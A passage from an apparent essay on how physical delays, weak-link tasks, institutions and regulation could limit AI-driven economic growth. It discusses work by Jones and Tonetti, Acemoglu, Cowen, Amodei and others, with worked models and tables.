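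New power stations also have to wait for a grid connection. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up 2025 Edition* (2025), the typical American project that opened in 2024 took 55 months to get from connection request to commercial operation, up from 22 months in 2008. Projects differ from year to year, but the physics of connecting a generator hasn't changed, so most of the increase probably comes from crowded queues, grid studies and equipment shortages. The wait can also fall. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports a median of 4.8 years in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5.

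Heavy investment has not removed these delays so far. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) reports that five technology companies now invest more than the world spends on oil and gas production. But the agency has kept its central forecast of data centre electricity demand in 2030 close to the one it made in 2025, because energy equipment and chips are in short supply. Some developers plan to avoid the grid by generating power on site. They have proposed 70 gigawatts of capacity this way, but *The IEA Weighs in* puts the amount under construction at only 5.6 gigawatts.

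### Waiting for biology

Some of the waiting in a drug trial is unavoidable. A trial that measures five-year survival can't finish until five years after the last patient joins, however clever the drug's designers are.

The length of a clinical trial depends partly on how well the drug works. If one drug's effect is half as large as another's, researchers need about four times as many patients to detect it with the same confidence. Amodei says the average cancer drug extends survival by only a few months, and he attributes much of the slowness of trials to drugs that barely work. A drug that cured most patients would need a smaller and often shorter trial. By designing better drugs, AI could therefore shorten trials, though researchers would still need time to find side effects that appear late.

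### Parallel experiments, simulation and better instruments

Running experiments in parallel saves time only when they don't depend on each other. A laboratory with enough equipment can finish 100 independent three-month tests in three months, but the tests take 25 years if each depends on the result of the one before. Amodei believes that many of the major remaining discoveries in biology are independent of one another, so AI could make them at ten times the present rate or more. However, he expects that any single project will still need a minimum number of successive rounds. He is therefore "very skeptical" that AI could produce 100 years of progress in one year, although he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten.

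Simulation can replace some experiments. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, can predict a protein's shape in minutes or hours, while measuring it in a laboratory can take months or years. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 shapes that scientists had measured over about five decades. Simulation works best where people have already collected that kind of data, and for many questions about the human body they haven't. The Exyte executive also recommends testing a digital copy of a chip factory before construction to catch problems early, but builders still have to pour about 785,000 cubic yards of concrete.

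Better instruments can shorten long waits. If a blood test could show how fast a person was ageing, a trial of an anti-ageing drug might take months instead of decades. Amodei suggests that reliable measures of this kind may be what the field needs most. Researchers could check the test against old blood samples from people who have since died. That would show that the test predicts lifespan, but not that a drug which improves the test result also makes people live longer. To be sure of that, they would need at least one trial long enough to see whether people who took such a drug lived longer.

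### Crash programmes

During the Second World War, the United States had strong reasons to produce things quickly and an enormous budget. In 1941 the first Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, took about eight months to build. By 1943 the average was about six weeks. The shipyards welded the hulls instead of riveting them, and built large sections in parallel before joining them.

The factories themselves took longer. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in 1941, completed its first bombers there in the autumn of 1942, and reached its target of one an hour only in 1944. It took this long even with government backing and a design, the B-24, that had first flown in 1939. Three years from groundbreaking to full output is at the fast end of Wei's estimate for a chip factory.

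The US economy as a whole still grew by 17 to 19% each year from 1941 to 1943, according to official figures. Part of this growth came from putting unemployed people to work, which a country can do only once, and economists disagree about how to value weapons. But the physical limits of the 1940s evidently allowed growth fast enough to double output in a little over four years if it had continued.

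xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, saved time on its first Colossus data centre by using an existing building. The company says it was told to expect the project to take 24 months and finished in four. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that xAI put the data centre in a former Electrolux factory, although OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2* describes the project as "erected from scratch in 122 days". American carmakers had a similar advantage in 1942, when they switched existing plants to military production.

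Faster design would have saved little time in developing Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna, a biotechnology company, settled its vaccine design within about two days. The first volunteer received a dose in March, the large trial began in July, and US regulators authorised the vaccine in December. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved about two days, less than 1% of those eleven months.

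Most of the time saved came from doing steps in parallel. Companies overlapped the stages of their trials and made doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, while governments carried much of the financial risk. Large trials also shortened the wait for enough volunteers to catch the virus for researchers to compare the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups. Doubling the number of volunteers roughly halves that wait.

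More volunteers could not have shortened the three or four weeks between doses, or the two months of follow-up that US regulators wanted for at least half of the participants. Together these took about three months. Amodei says the vaccines arguably should have been approved in about two months, but that would have required accepting much less follow-up.

The two days of design also came after decades of research on messenger RNA and earlier coronaviruses. AI might have saved far more time in those decades than in the final eleven months. Amodei argues that major discoveries in biology often come years later than they could have. For example, scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.

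### What the delays allow

Even if each site takes three years to build, capacity can double in less time because companies can build many sites at once. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, although each site typically takes more than a year to build. Data centres can grow this fast partly because they are still a small part of the economy and can draw money, workers and equipment from the rest of it.

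The delays matter more once new factories have to pay for the next ones. Suppose an economy would grow at a rate g₀ if every investment started producing immediately. If investments instead take an average of T years to start producing, a simple model gives a growth rate g that satisfies:

g × (1 + g × T) = g₀

An average delay of one year reduces growth from 30% to about 24%, and three years reduces it to about 19%. An economy that would otherwise double every year grows by only about 40% with a three-year delay. Erdil and Besiroglu modeled such delays and called the reduction in growth minor. That seems fair for short delays but too optimistic for long ones, especially when growth is very fast. Still, 19% would be close to the wartime peak and about ten times the usual US rate.

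Physical limits rule out the version of the singularity view in which AI makes every possible invention within days, because many individual experiments take longer than that. They also rule out rebuilding the physical economy within months, because new chip factories and power stations take years even where construction is fast. These limits would still allow AI to improve software within months on existing chips, and to get more out of existing factories and laboratories.

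A transformation within a few years is also physically possible but would be hard to achieve. Companies would have to start building much of the capacity before they knew what AI could do with it, as the vaccine makers did with their doses. American builders would have to match Taiwanese construction times, and the new designs would have to work after very few rounds of testing.

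## How much can growth rise while some tasks still need people?

Machines have taken over many tasks since 1870, yet US income per person has grown by only about 2% a year. Many growth economists explain this with weak links, which are necessary tasks that improve slowly. Jones points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but the owner's productivity is still limited by the time it takes a person to decide which matrix to invert.

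### The O-ring model and Baumol's cost disease

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because cold weather stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer named a model of production after them. In the O-ring model, making a product takes several tasks, and each worker's skill determines how close their task comes to perfection, from 0 to 100%. The product's value is proportional to those percentages multiplied together.

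Suppose a product takes ten tasks and workers do each one at 90% of perfect quality. The firm then gets 0.9^10, or about 35%, of the value of a perfect product. If AI does nine of the tasks perfectly, the firm gets 90%, and better AI can't raise that figure until it can also do the tenth task.

The worker who does the tenth task has become more valuable. Doing that task perfectly would have added about 4 percentage points to the product's value before the automation, and would now add 10. Automating some tasks can therefore raise the pay of the people who do the others.

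In the 1960s, William Baumol described a related effect on prices, known as Baumol's cost disease. A Beethoven string quartet needs four players and takes about as long to perform as it did in 1826. Factory workers produce far more per hour than they did then, and their wages have risen accordingly. Concert halls have to pay musicians more too, or the musicians will find other work, so concerts become more expensive compared with factory goods.

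When productivity rises faster in some sectors than in others, overall growth slows because people spend a shrinking share of their income on whatever becomes cheap, unless they can easily use it in place of other things. Suppose productivity rises by 10% a year in one sector and 1% in another. If people spend half their income on each, overall productivity grows by about 5.5% a year. Once the fast sector's share has shrunk to a tenth, it grows by only 1.9%, although neither sector has slowed down. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI, arguing that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

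Computers have followed Baumol's pattern so far. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate that the share of US private business income paid for the use of computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Firms use far more computing power than they did then, but its price has fallen faster than their use has grown.

### What free software would add to output

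Jones and Tonetti describe output as a combination of many tasks:

Y = (Σ αᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i that the economy performs, and αᵢ is the weight of that task. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below one, the economy needs every task. Within each task, machines and workers are perfect substitutes, so firms use whichever is cheaper.

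At an elasticity of one half, the formula simplifies to Y = 1 ÷ Σ(αᵢ ÷ Yᵢ). With two equally important tasks and one unit of each, output is 1 ÷ (½ + ½) = 1. If AI can then do an unlimited amount of the first task, that task's term falls to zero and output only doubles, to 1 ÷ ½ = 2.

So far we have assumed that the people who used to do the first task are idle. If they instead move to the second task and double the amount done, output is 1 ÷ ¼ = 4.

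The same reasoning works for any task or group of tasks. In a competitive market, a task's share of total costs, s, is also its share of the sum inside the brackets. Making the task free removes that share and leaves 1 − s. If all other inputs stay where they are, output rises by the factor:

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

At an elasticity of one half, the exponent is 1, so the factor is 1 ÷ (1 − s). Software is about 2% of US GDP, so if it became infinitely productive and cost nothing, GDP would rise by about 2%.

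The heat pump installer has an elasticity of zero, the limiting case. No amount of extra office work makes up for a missing fitter, so the formula correctly gives no gain. Moving the freed workers to the remaining tasks changes the exponent to 1 ÷ (1 − σ), if the tasks are equal and only people do them. For the installer, whose office staff were a quarter of the workforce, output then rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.75, from 300 to 400 installations. At an elasticity of one half, with nine tenths of tasks free, output rises a hundredfold, the same size as the one-time jump that Erdil and Besiroglu considered.

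The elasticity matters more and more as it approaches one. This table shows how many times larger output becomes when other inputs stay fixed.

| Elasticity | Software is free (2% of costs) | A third of costs is free | Half of costs is free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 38 | 512 |
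| 1 | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

The middle column is a rough estimate of what would happen if AI did all cognitive work. About two thirds of GDP goes to labour, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this share pays for cognitive tasks. At an elasticity of 0.3, their formula gives a GDP gain of just under a fifth. Conversable Economist reports a similar example from Jones's essay, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19%, matching the table's figure for an elasticity of 0.2.

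These are one-time gains. If cognitive work became free over ten years and output rose by half, growth would be about four percentage points higher for that decade and then fall back. But the formula leaves out any effect on research, which is the main reason people who hold the singularity view expect growth to keep rising.

No one has measured the elasticity between tasks directly, so Jones and Tonetti rely on estimates of how easily firms substitute capital for labour, which mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits, because firms can also respond to high wages by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute than individual tasks are. Their preferred value fell from 0.5 in slides from January 2026 to 0.3 in the March version of the paper. If cognitive work were free, the gain would be 50% with the first value and 19% with the second.

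### How much past growth came from automation?

In the model, a firm replaces a worker with a machine as soon as the machine becomes slightly cheaper. The two cost almost the same at that point, so the switch itself adds almost nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because the machine improves much faster than the worker would have.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in US private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Machines accounted for about 35% of costs between 1950 and 2023, so their lead added about 1.3 points a year to TFP growth. Actual TFP growth was 1.2% a year, which leaves slightly less than zero for improvements in people's performance and everything else. This seems plausible because the official data already exclude the effect of better education, and a graduate without a computer probably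 writes an essay about as fast as a graduate did in 1950.

They then suppose that firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. By 2023 those tasks would have cost almost nothing, and further improvements would hardly have raised output. At least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared. On this account, the economy grew mainly because firms kept automating new tasks.

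To calculate this, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines did in each decade. Official statistics don't record that, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches for sources and writes reports. For each industry, they asked it to list at least a hundred tasks that people could do in principle and that the industry needed both in 1950 and today. They then asked how much of each task firms had automated in each decade. By its estimates, machines did about a third of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. These estimates imply that firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

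Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and their results depend heavily on it. If the true automation rate was half the measured one, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The March version doesn't give the lost growth for that case, but the January slides put it at 45%, using a higher elasticity. The loss also depends on the elasticity. It is 57% at an elasticity of 0.1 and 134% at 0.5, and the latter would mean that productivity would have fallen since 1950 without automation. An earlier version by Jones and Tonetti concluded that essentially all TFP growth would have disappeared, while Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk, puts automation's contribution at around half. The evidence supports the claim that automation was a major source of growth, but not a figure as exact as 87%.

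### Two simulations of the future

For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti let automation speed up research as well as production. Automation raises output, which pays for more research, and that research produces better machines that automate more tasks. This is a version of the feedback loop behind the singularity view, with weak links added.

In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060 incomes are 13% higher than they would have been if growth had stayed constant. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their lead over people was 9.5 points a year. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060. (As in the software example, some minimum doubling time would prevent that in practice.)

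The second simulation starts with growth of 4.2% a year, well above the US average for the 2020s. Jones and Tonetti present the simulations as extremes and expect reality to be a mixture of the two.

Both simulations assume that people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Jones and Tonetti also tried versions in which machines eventually do everything, and versions in which 3% of tasks always need people. In the slow simulation, all these versions look the same for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes if automation is complete, but if some tasks always need people, it eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. Modest growth over the next few decades would therefore be almost no evidence of which long-run path the economy was on.

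Even strong feedback can take a long time to produce an explosion. In the model, growth explodes if a measure of the feedback is above one, and it is 1.4 in the January slides. Output then becomes infinite after 1 ÷ (0.4 × the initial growth rate) years, the same calculation that gave 50 years in the software example. With initial growth of 1.4% a year, that is 178 years. In the March version's slow simulation, the measure is 0.95, just below the threshold. Growth would eventually level off at 19% a year, but it would rise so slowly that it would still be only 2.5% in 2075.

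These numbers are preliminary. In slides from May 2026, Jones's updated slow simulation barely changes, but the fast one is faster. The growth rates marked on the fast simulation's chart rose from 4.2%, 6.1% and 9.6% in March to 4.7%, 7.3% and 13%.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu's forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is also low, but for a different reason. He uses a standard result that holds for small changes, whatever the elasticity. If a technology cuts the cost of some tasks, TFP rises by those tasks' share of the economy times the average saving.

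| Step | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Share of work that AI could affect | 19.9% |
| Part of it that firms could profitably automate within ten years | 23% |
| Share of work that AI actually changes (19.9% × 23%) | 4.6% |
| Saving in labour costs on that work | 27% |
| Saving in total costs, since labour is a little over half of them | 14.4% |
| TFP gain over ten years (4.6% × 14.4%) | 0.66% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points |

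The 27% saving is the average of two results, 40% for professionals doing writing tasks with ChatGPT and 14% for customer support agents using an AI assistant. Acemoglu then lowers his ten-year figure to a little over half a per cent, because those tasks were easy and AI will probably save less on harder ones.

Aghion and Bunel keep this method but question the inputs. They use studies in which AI affects a larger share of work, expect firms to automate more of that work as computing gets cheaper, and consider larger savings per task. Jones and Tonetti cite Aghion and Bunel's result as 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's. Moderate assumptions are enough to produce this result because the inputs multiply. For example, if AI could affect half of all work, firms automated 60% of that half, and total costs on the automated work fell by 23%, TFP would rise by 6.9% in ten years.

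The 23% in the second row now looks like the least reliable input. It comes from a study of computer vision that estimated how much of that work was worth automating at the prices of the time. Both trials behind the 27% used AI systems from 2023 or earlier. Better and cheaper AI would raise several of these inputs at once, so Acemoglu's estimate is a reasonable forecast for the AI of 2023 but is of little use for predicting the effects of much more capable AI. The weak-link argument doesn't have this problem, because it already assumes that AI is infinitely good at the tasks it automates.

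### Radiologists since 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. There are more radiologists today and they earn more, which Jones uses as an example of weak links.

Deena Mousa reports in a 2025 article for the magazine *Works in Progress* that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year, and that radiologists earned about $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by more than a third in that time, so the real increase in pay was closer to a tenth.

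In a study of three hospitals that Mousa cites, radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also advise other doctors, talk to patients, decide which scans to do and train junior colleagues. If AI interpreted all the images, a hospital with the same number of patients could manage with about a third fewer radiologists. It would need all of them again if the number of patients rose by 56%, which could happen if scans became cheaper and faster. Jones argues that automating three quarters of a job can raise wages, as in the O-ring model, but automating all of it lowers them, as he expects will happen to Uber drivers.

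Radiology is an imperfect test of this, because AI has not taken over the 36% either. Most approved systems are designed to detect particular conditions in particular kinds of scan, and hospitals generally still need a doctor to sign the report. So the high demand for radiologists also reflects the limits of the technology and the rules for using it. Hinton has since said that he was talking only about image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

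### Could AI reach the last tasks sooner?

Jones and Tonetti list work that seems likely to need people for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor, a blog that discussed their paper in July 2026, predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at any of those tasks that economic growth requires. Its author expects robots to be able to do general physical work around then, and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. In the fastest case in the newer version of the paper that he cites, growth reaches 13% by 2040.

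He accepts the model and says it would produce his forecast under his assumptions. That seems right. Once machines do every task, the elasticity between tasks no longer protects jobs or slows growth, and growth in the model explodes. The disagreement is about how fast automation will be. By ChatGPT's estimates, people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. To reduce that to 1% by 2030, firms would have to automate about a third of the remaining tasks every year. The historical rate is 1.7%, and even in the computer industry it was only about 4%.

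He expects such a break because earlier machines each did one job, while AI systems now learn skills that transfer from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this. He is right that a trend from the age of single-purpose machines can't rule out a break. But his evidence comes mostly from tests of cognitive work, and he has to assume that physical work will follow the same pattern. Jones offers self-driving cars as a counterexample. Several cars drove themselves across a desert course in a 2005 race organised by DARPA, the US military research agency, but people still do most of the driving more than twenty years later.

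Coey also objects to the model's structure. It assumes that new ideas improve machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas real companies have strong reasons to direct their research at the bottlenecks, where profits are highest. This would lead to the last tasks being automated sooner. However, companies had the same incentives in the past, so the historical rate of 1.7% already includes much of their effect. For the objection to change the result much, AI would have to make bottleneck research much more productive than before. This may happen, but the model cannot predict it.

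Coey also suggests adding digital workers, a kind of labour that companies can increase by investing. The model can already represent them, because machines in it can completely replace people at any task the machines can do. Adding more digital workers speeds up growth a lot if they can do the tasks that still need people, but only slightly if they can do just the tasks that machines already do cheaply, as the formula for free software shows.

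His objection about joint production is harder to answer. In the model, a worker or a machine does each task alone, so better machines never make people better at the tasks that still need them. But a teacher can use AI to prepare lessons, and an electrician can use it to find a fault behind a wall. If tools like these helped people improve at the remaining tasks by 2% a year, instead of the 0.5% the model assumes, long-run growth would also be 2%, even if machines could never take over those tasks. Jones and Tonetti chose the 0.5% largely by introspection, though it fits their finding that people's own performance has improved very little since 1950.

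## How do institutions and established firms slow a technology that works?

Organisations often wait years to adopt a technology that works and would save them money, and some never adopt it. Jones and Tonetti assume instead that firms automate a task as soon as it pays. Cowen expects such delays to keep AI's effect on growth small.

### Cowen's argument

In February 2025 Cowen set out his view in nine points. The first is that Baumol's cost disease gives the least productive sectors a growing share of the economy. Many of these sectors belong to the government or depend on its money, and he expects them to adopt AI late and use it badly. The second is that human bottlenecks, which can include employees who hate AI, matter more as AI gets better. If AI produced good ideas for drugs ten times as fast, the supply of new drugs would depend on how quickly the Food and Drug Administration (FDA),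 the US regulator, approved them.

His third point, which applies the O-ring model, is that people will soon be the weakest members of teams that include AI systems, so much of the extra intelligence will go to waste. He adds that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more, and infers that more intelligence would not raise productivity dramatically. The earnings evidence is weak, because a wage reflects what an employee is worth to one employer and leaves out most of the value of a discovery that everyone else can use.

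He doubts that standard growth models can predict how long people will take to fit AI into everything else they do, and notes that new technologies usually spread more slowly than experts expect. US growth has stayed near 2% for a very long time, for reasons he says he can't explain, so he argues that nobody should be confident in a forecast far from that rate. He guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to growth. He adds that market prices do not reflect an expectation of rapid transformation, and that his argument does not depend on pessimism about the AI models.

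In an earlier column, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI*, Cowen guessed that AI would add a quarter to half a percentage point to annual growth. At the upper figure, US income per person would rise from about $80,000 to almost $275,000 in fifty years, compared with almost $215,000 without the extra growth. The column compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when British growth was about 0.6% a year from 1760 to 1780 and reached only 2.4% in its best period, from 1831 to 1873. Each step had to wait for others. A steel factory might need a railway, for example, and railway builders had to agree on a gauge. This supports Cowen's view that the gains will come slowly, but British growth did quadruple, and quadrupling today's 2% would give 8%.

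The column also points out that economic development in Korea, China and India has added a huge number of potential researchers to the world economy without raising US growth, which was higher in the 1960s. This evidence is weakened by the fact that ideas have become harder to find, so growth might have fallen further without the extra researchers.

Cowen's forecast barely changed in 2026. According to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he told a conference in New York on 21 May that AI would raise growth only from about 2% to about 2.5% because of human bottlenecks. Fortune (2026) reports that he expects 40% to 50% of the US economy to be "very slow to adjust", including government, higher education, health care and non-profits.

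The slow sectors alone cannot explain why Cowen expects AI to add only half a percentage point to growth. If 45% of the economy gained nothing from AI and the rest grew 10 points faster, overall growth would at first rise by 5.5 points. For it to rise by half a point, the rest could speed up by only about 0.9 points. Cowen therefore also has to assume that AI does fairly little for the faster sectors, or that their share of the economy shrinks quickly. He makes something like the first assumption in an interview published by Sana Labs, an AI company, where he says that few parts of the economy are free of bottlenecks, though some that are, such as coding, are very important.

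Amodei describes Cowen as expecting radical change in 50 or 100 years, but the short comment he was referring to gives no date. In that comment, in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), Cowen agrees with much of Amodei's essay but sees human imperfections and institutional and legal constraints as "more binding than Dario does". Amodei says in a footnote that he doesn't think Cowen fully holds the extreme view that change will be slow. On Cowen's numbers, AI would make Americans about 28% richer after fifty years than they would otherwise have been, which is hardly radical. But he also suggests that the extra growth could mean a cure for most cancers in 30 years instead of 70 or 80, which many people would call radical whatever happened to GDP.

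### The older stagnation thesis

Cowen had already argued in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that the United States had grown rich on "low-hanging fruit", such as free land, a few powerful inventions and the first generations of bright children to get a good education. By the 1970s it had picked most of that fruit, and the typical family's income had grown slowly since.

Robert Gordon of Northwestern University argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that electric light, running water, the car and antibiotics transformed daily life between 1870 and 1970, and that a society can make each of those changes only once. By his figures, total factor productivity grew about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970 and only about 0.6% from 1970 to 1994. Computers raised the rate to about 1% for a decade, and then it fell to 0.4%. He expected inequality, government debt, an ageing population and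 slower gains in education to hold incomes back further.

This thesis is mainly about running out of good ideas. Millions of AI researchers could find the remaining ideas if they are merely harder to find, but AI will help much less if few are left. A 2017 paper by Aghion and others, quoted in an *Economist* article excerpted by Marginal Revolution, compares AI to better fishermen, who can't change what is in the pond.

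Eli Dourado, chief economist at the Abundance Institute, also dates American stagnation to about 1973. But he puts much more weight on policy, and argues that rules hold back the largest sectors more than a lack of technology does. Productivity has grown very fast in computer manufacturing but very slowly in construction and in health care, which is about 18% of US GDP. In *Eli Dourado AMA*, he tells policy researchers to concentrate on health, housing, energy and transport, and on problems such as permitting that affect all of them. If Dourado is right, an AI that invents better treatments or building methods will add little to growth until the rules change, but changing them could raise growth even without AI.

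### How the losers can block a change

Suppose an AI system could prepare building permits for a city. It would save a million households $10 each, or $10 million a year, and cost 100 permit consultants $50,000 each, or $5 million, so the city as a whole would gain. But every consultant will go to a council meeting to oppose the system, and few households will go to support it for the sake of $10.

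The economic historian Joel Mokyr uses this imbalance to explain why technically creative societies often stop being creative. People who would lose in the market turn to politics, where they can ask for bans, licences or protection. Many European cities banned the ribbon loom in the seventeenth century at the request of weavers who used older looms. When the Luddites smashed textile machines between 1811 and 1816, the British government sided with the machines' owners, sending troops and making machine-breaking punishable by death.

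Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott estimated how much blocking new technology can reduce output. In their 1999 model, the workers in each industry have a monopoly on supplying labour for the existing production process, and they use it to keep out better methods. Abolishing these monopolies could roughly triple output without any extra labour or capital. The calculation concerns why some countries are poor and isn't an estimate for the United States, where few groups have so much power.

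In a 1996 model by Per Krusell and José-Víctor Ríos-Rull, people learn skills that fit only the current technology, then vote on whether to allow a better one. Those who have just invested in the old skills vote against it. The economy can stagnate for a long time while they are in the majority, then grow again when they lose it.

AI might face stronger opposition than the textile machines did. New Savanna's summary of Cowen's talk lists elite professionals among the people who stand to lose. Most Luddites couldn't vote, while doctors and lawyers have professional bodies that often help governments write the rules for their work.

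Because the gains exceed the losses, the winners can also pay the losers to accept a change. Shipping companies did this in 1960, when dockworkers on the US West Coast agreed to let them use containers and machinery. In return, the companies paid about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed wages.

### Licences, approvals and liability

More than a fifth of American workers hold an occupational licence. Licensing rules can require a person to do a task, or at least sign off on it, even when an AI system does it better. Approval rules for products and projects, such as drugs, power stations and blocks of flats, can delay the work that AI creates as well as AI itself. A post on Marginal Revolution points out that many of the new jobs may be in energy and biomedical trials, where regulation would slow their creation.

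More reliable AI weakens the barrier that liability creates, but it doesn't change a law that requires a signature. Suppose a firm would save $40 on each document by letting AI write it without human review, but one unreviewed document in 50,000 leads to a claim for $3 million. The expected cost of claims is $60 a document, so the firm keeps its reviewers. If a better model halves the error rate, the expected cost falls to $30 and the firm can drop them.

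Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) argues that the need to review AI's work will keep productivity gains small. AI can make mistakes that look plausible, so someone who knows the subject has to spend time checking its work and take responsibility for it. In the article's example, Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, filed a court motion containing invented citations, which the opposing lawyers found before the firm did. Mistakes can do more damage when AI systems act on their own, such as by moving money or deleting a database, than when they only write text.

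### A trial with soccer-ball makers in Pakistan

A technology can fail to spread even when it is cheap, legal and profitable. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) tested this in Sialkot, a Pakistani city whose factories make about 30 million soccer balls a year. Workers there cut each ball's 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons from sheets of artificial leather. The researchers invented a new die, or cutting tool, that gets more pentagons out of each sheet. By a conservative estimate, it lowered a firm's total costs by about 1%, in an industry where profit margins average 8%.

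In May 2012 they gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms. Another 18 received its $300 value in cash, and 79 received nothing. They expected the first group to start using the die quickly. By August 2013 only five of the 35 had made more than 1,000 balls with it. One firm that had received nothing had also adopted it and bought 40 dies.

When asked why they weren't using the die, owners most often said that their employees resisted it. More than 90% of firms paid cutters by the piece, and the new die slowed them down, at least while they were learning. The cutters would earn less while the owner got the savings, so some told owners that the die didn't work well. The firm that bought 40 dies paid its cutters a monthly salary plus a bonus.

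In September 2013 the researchers ran a second experiment on the 31 firms from the first group that were still in business. They reminded 16 firms of the die's benefits. At the other 15, they gave the reminder, explained the conflict of interest to the owner, and offered one-time bonuses of $150 to one cutter and $120 to one printer, about a month's earnings, for showing the owner that they could use the die.

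| | Reminder only | Reminder and bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firms | 16 | 15 |
| Had not yet adopted the die | 13 | 13 |
| Accepted the bonus offer | – | 8 |
| Adopted within six months | 0 | 5 |

Atkin and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small, but the effect is still statistically significant in tests designed for small samples. The median firm could save about $413 a month with the die, so the two bonuses would have paid for themselves in about three weeks. Owners could have offered them at any time. Perhaps they didn't think of it, or perhaps changing how they paid people didn't seem worth the trouble. Most of the firms didn't adopt the die even with the bonus on offer.

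In office work, both firms and employees often have reasons to resist AI that works. A law firm that bills by the hour loses revenue when AI shortens a job, unless it changes how it charges. Firms also have trouble finding out what an AI system can do, because the employees who know best whether it can do their work have the most reason to say that it can't.

### What rules did to four technologies

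Amodei says that nuclear power, supersonic flight and lifts all work, but that regulation or misplaced fears have reduced their impact. He doesn't say how much of the reduction came from cost or weak demand.

US utilities cancelled every nuclear reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and then ordered no more for about thirty years. New safety rules made reactors slower and more expensive to build, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. But orders had collapsed before the accident, as growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became more expensive. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in a 2020 study that more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers, though regulation may have raised those too. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety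 regulation explained only part of the increase. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, two reactors licensed in 2012 opened about seven years late and at more than twice the planned cost, largely because of construction problems. Regulation hurt nuclear power, but lighter rules alone would probably not have made it cheap.

Cost matters even more in supersonic flight. The United States banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973, which ruled out routes such as New York to Los Angeles. Concorde could still cross the Atlantic, and did so until 2003, but only the British and French national airlines ever bought it. It carried about 100 passengers and burned several times as much fuel per seat as a jumbo jet. Dourado writes that airliners would now be crossing the Atlantic at Mach 4 if earlier gains in speed had continued, but no rule stopped airlines from flying faster over the ocean. In June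 2025 President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to lift the overland ban, so airlines' orders may eventually show how much demand the ban suppressed.

For housing, the case against regulation is much stronger, at least when it comes to the number of homes built. Texas has recently approved two to three times as many new homes per person as California, where prices are far higher and local rules far stricter. Regulation's effect on construction technology is less certain. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that output per construction worker in the United States fell by about 40% between 1970 and 2020. Leonardo D'Amico, Edward Glaeser and colleagues blame part of the decline on land-use rules, which keep projects too small for methods that are profitable only on a large scale. However, Katerra, a start-up that tried to build homes in factories, raised about $2 billion and went bankrupt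 in 2021, mostly because of its own costs and management.

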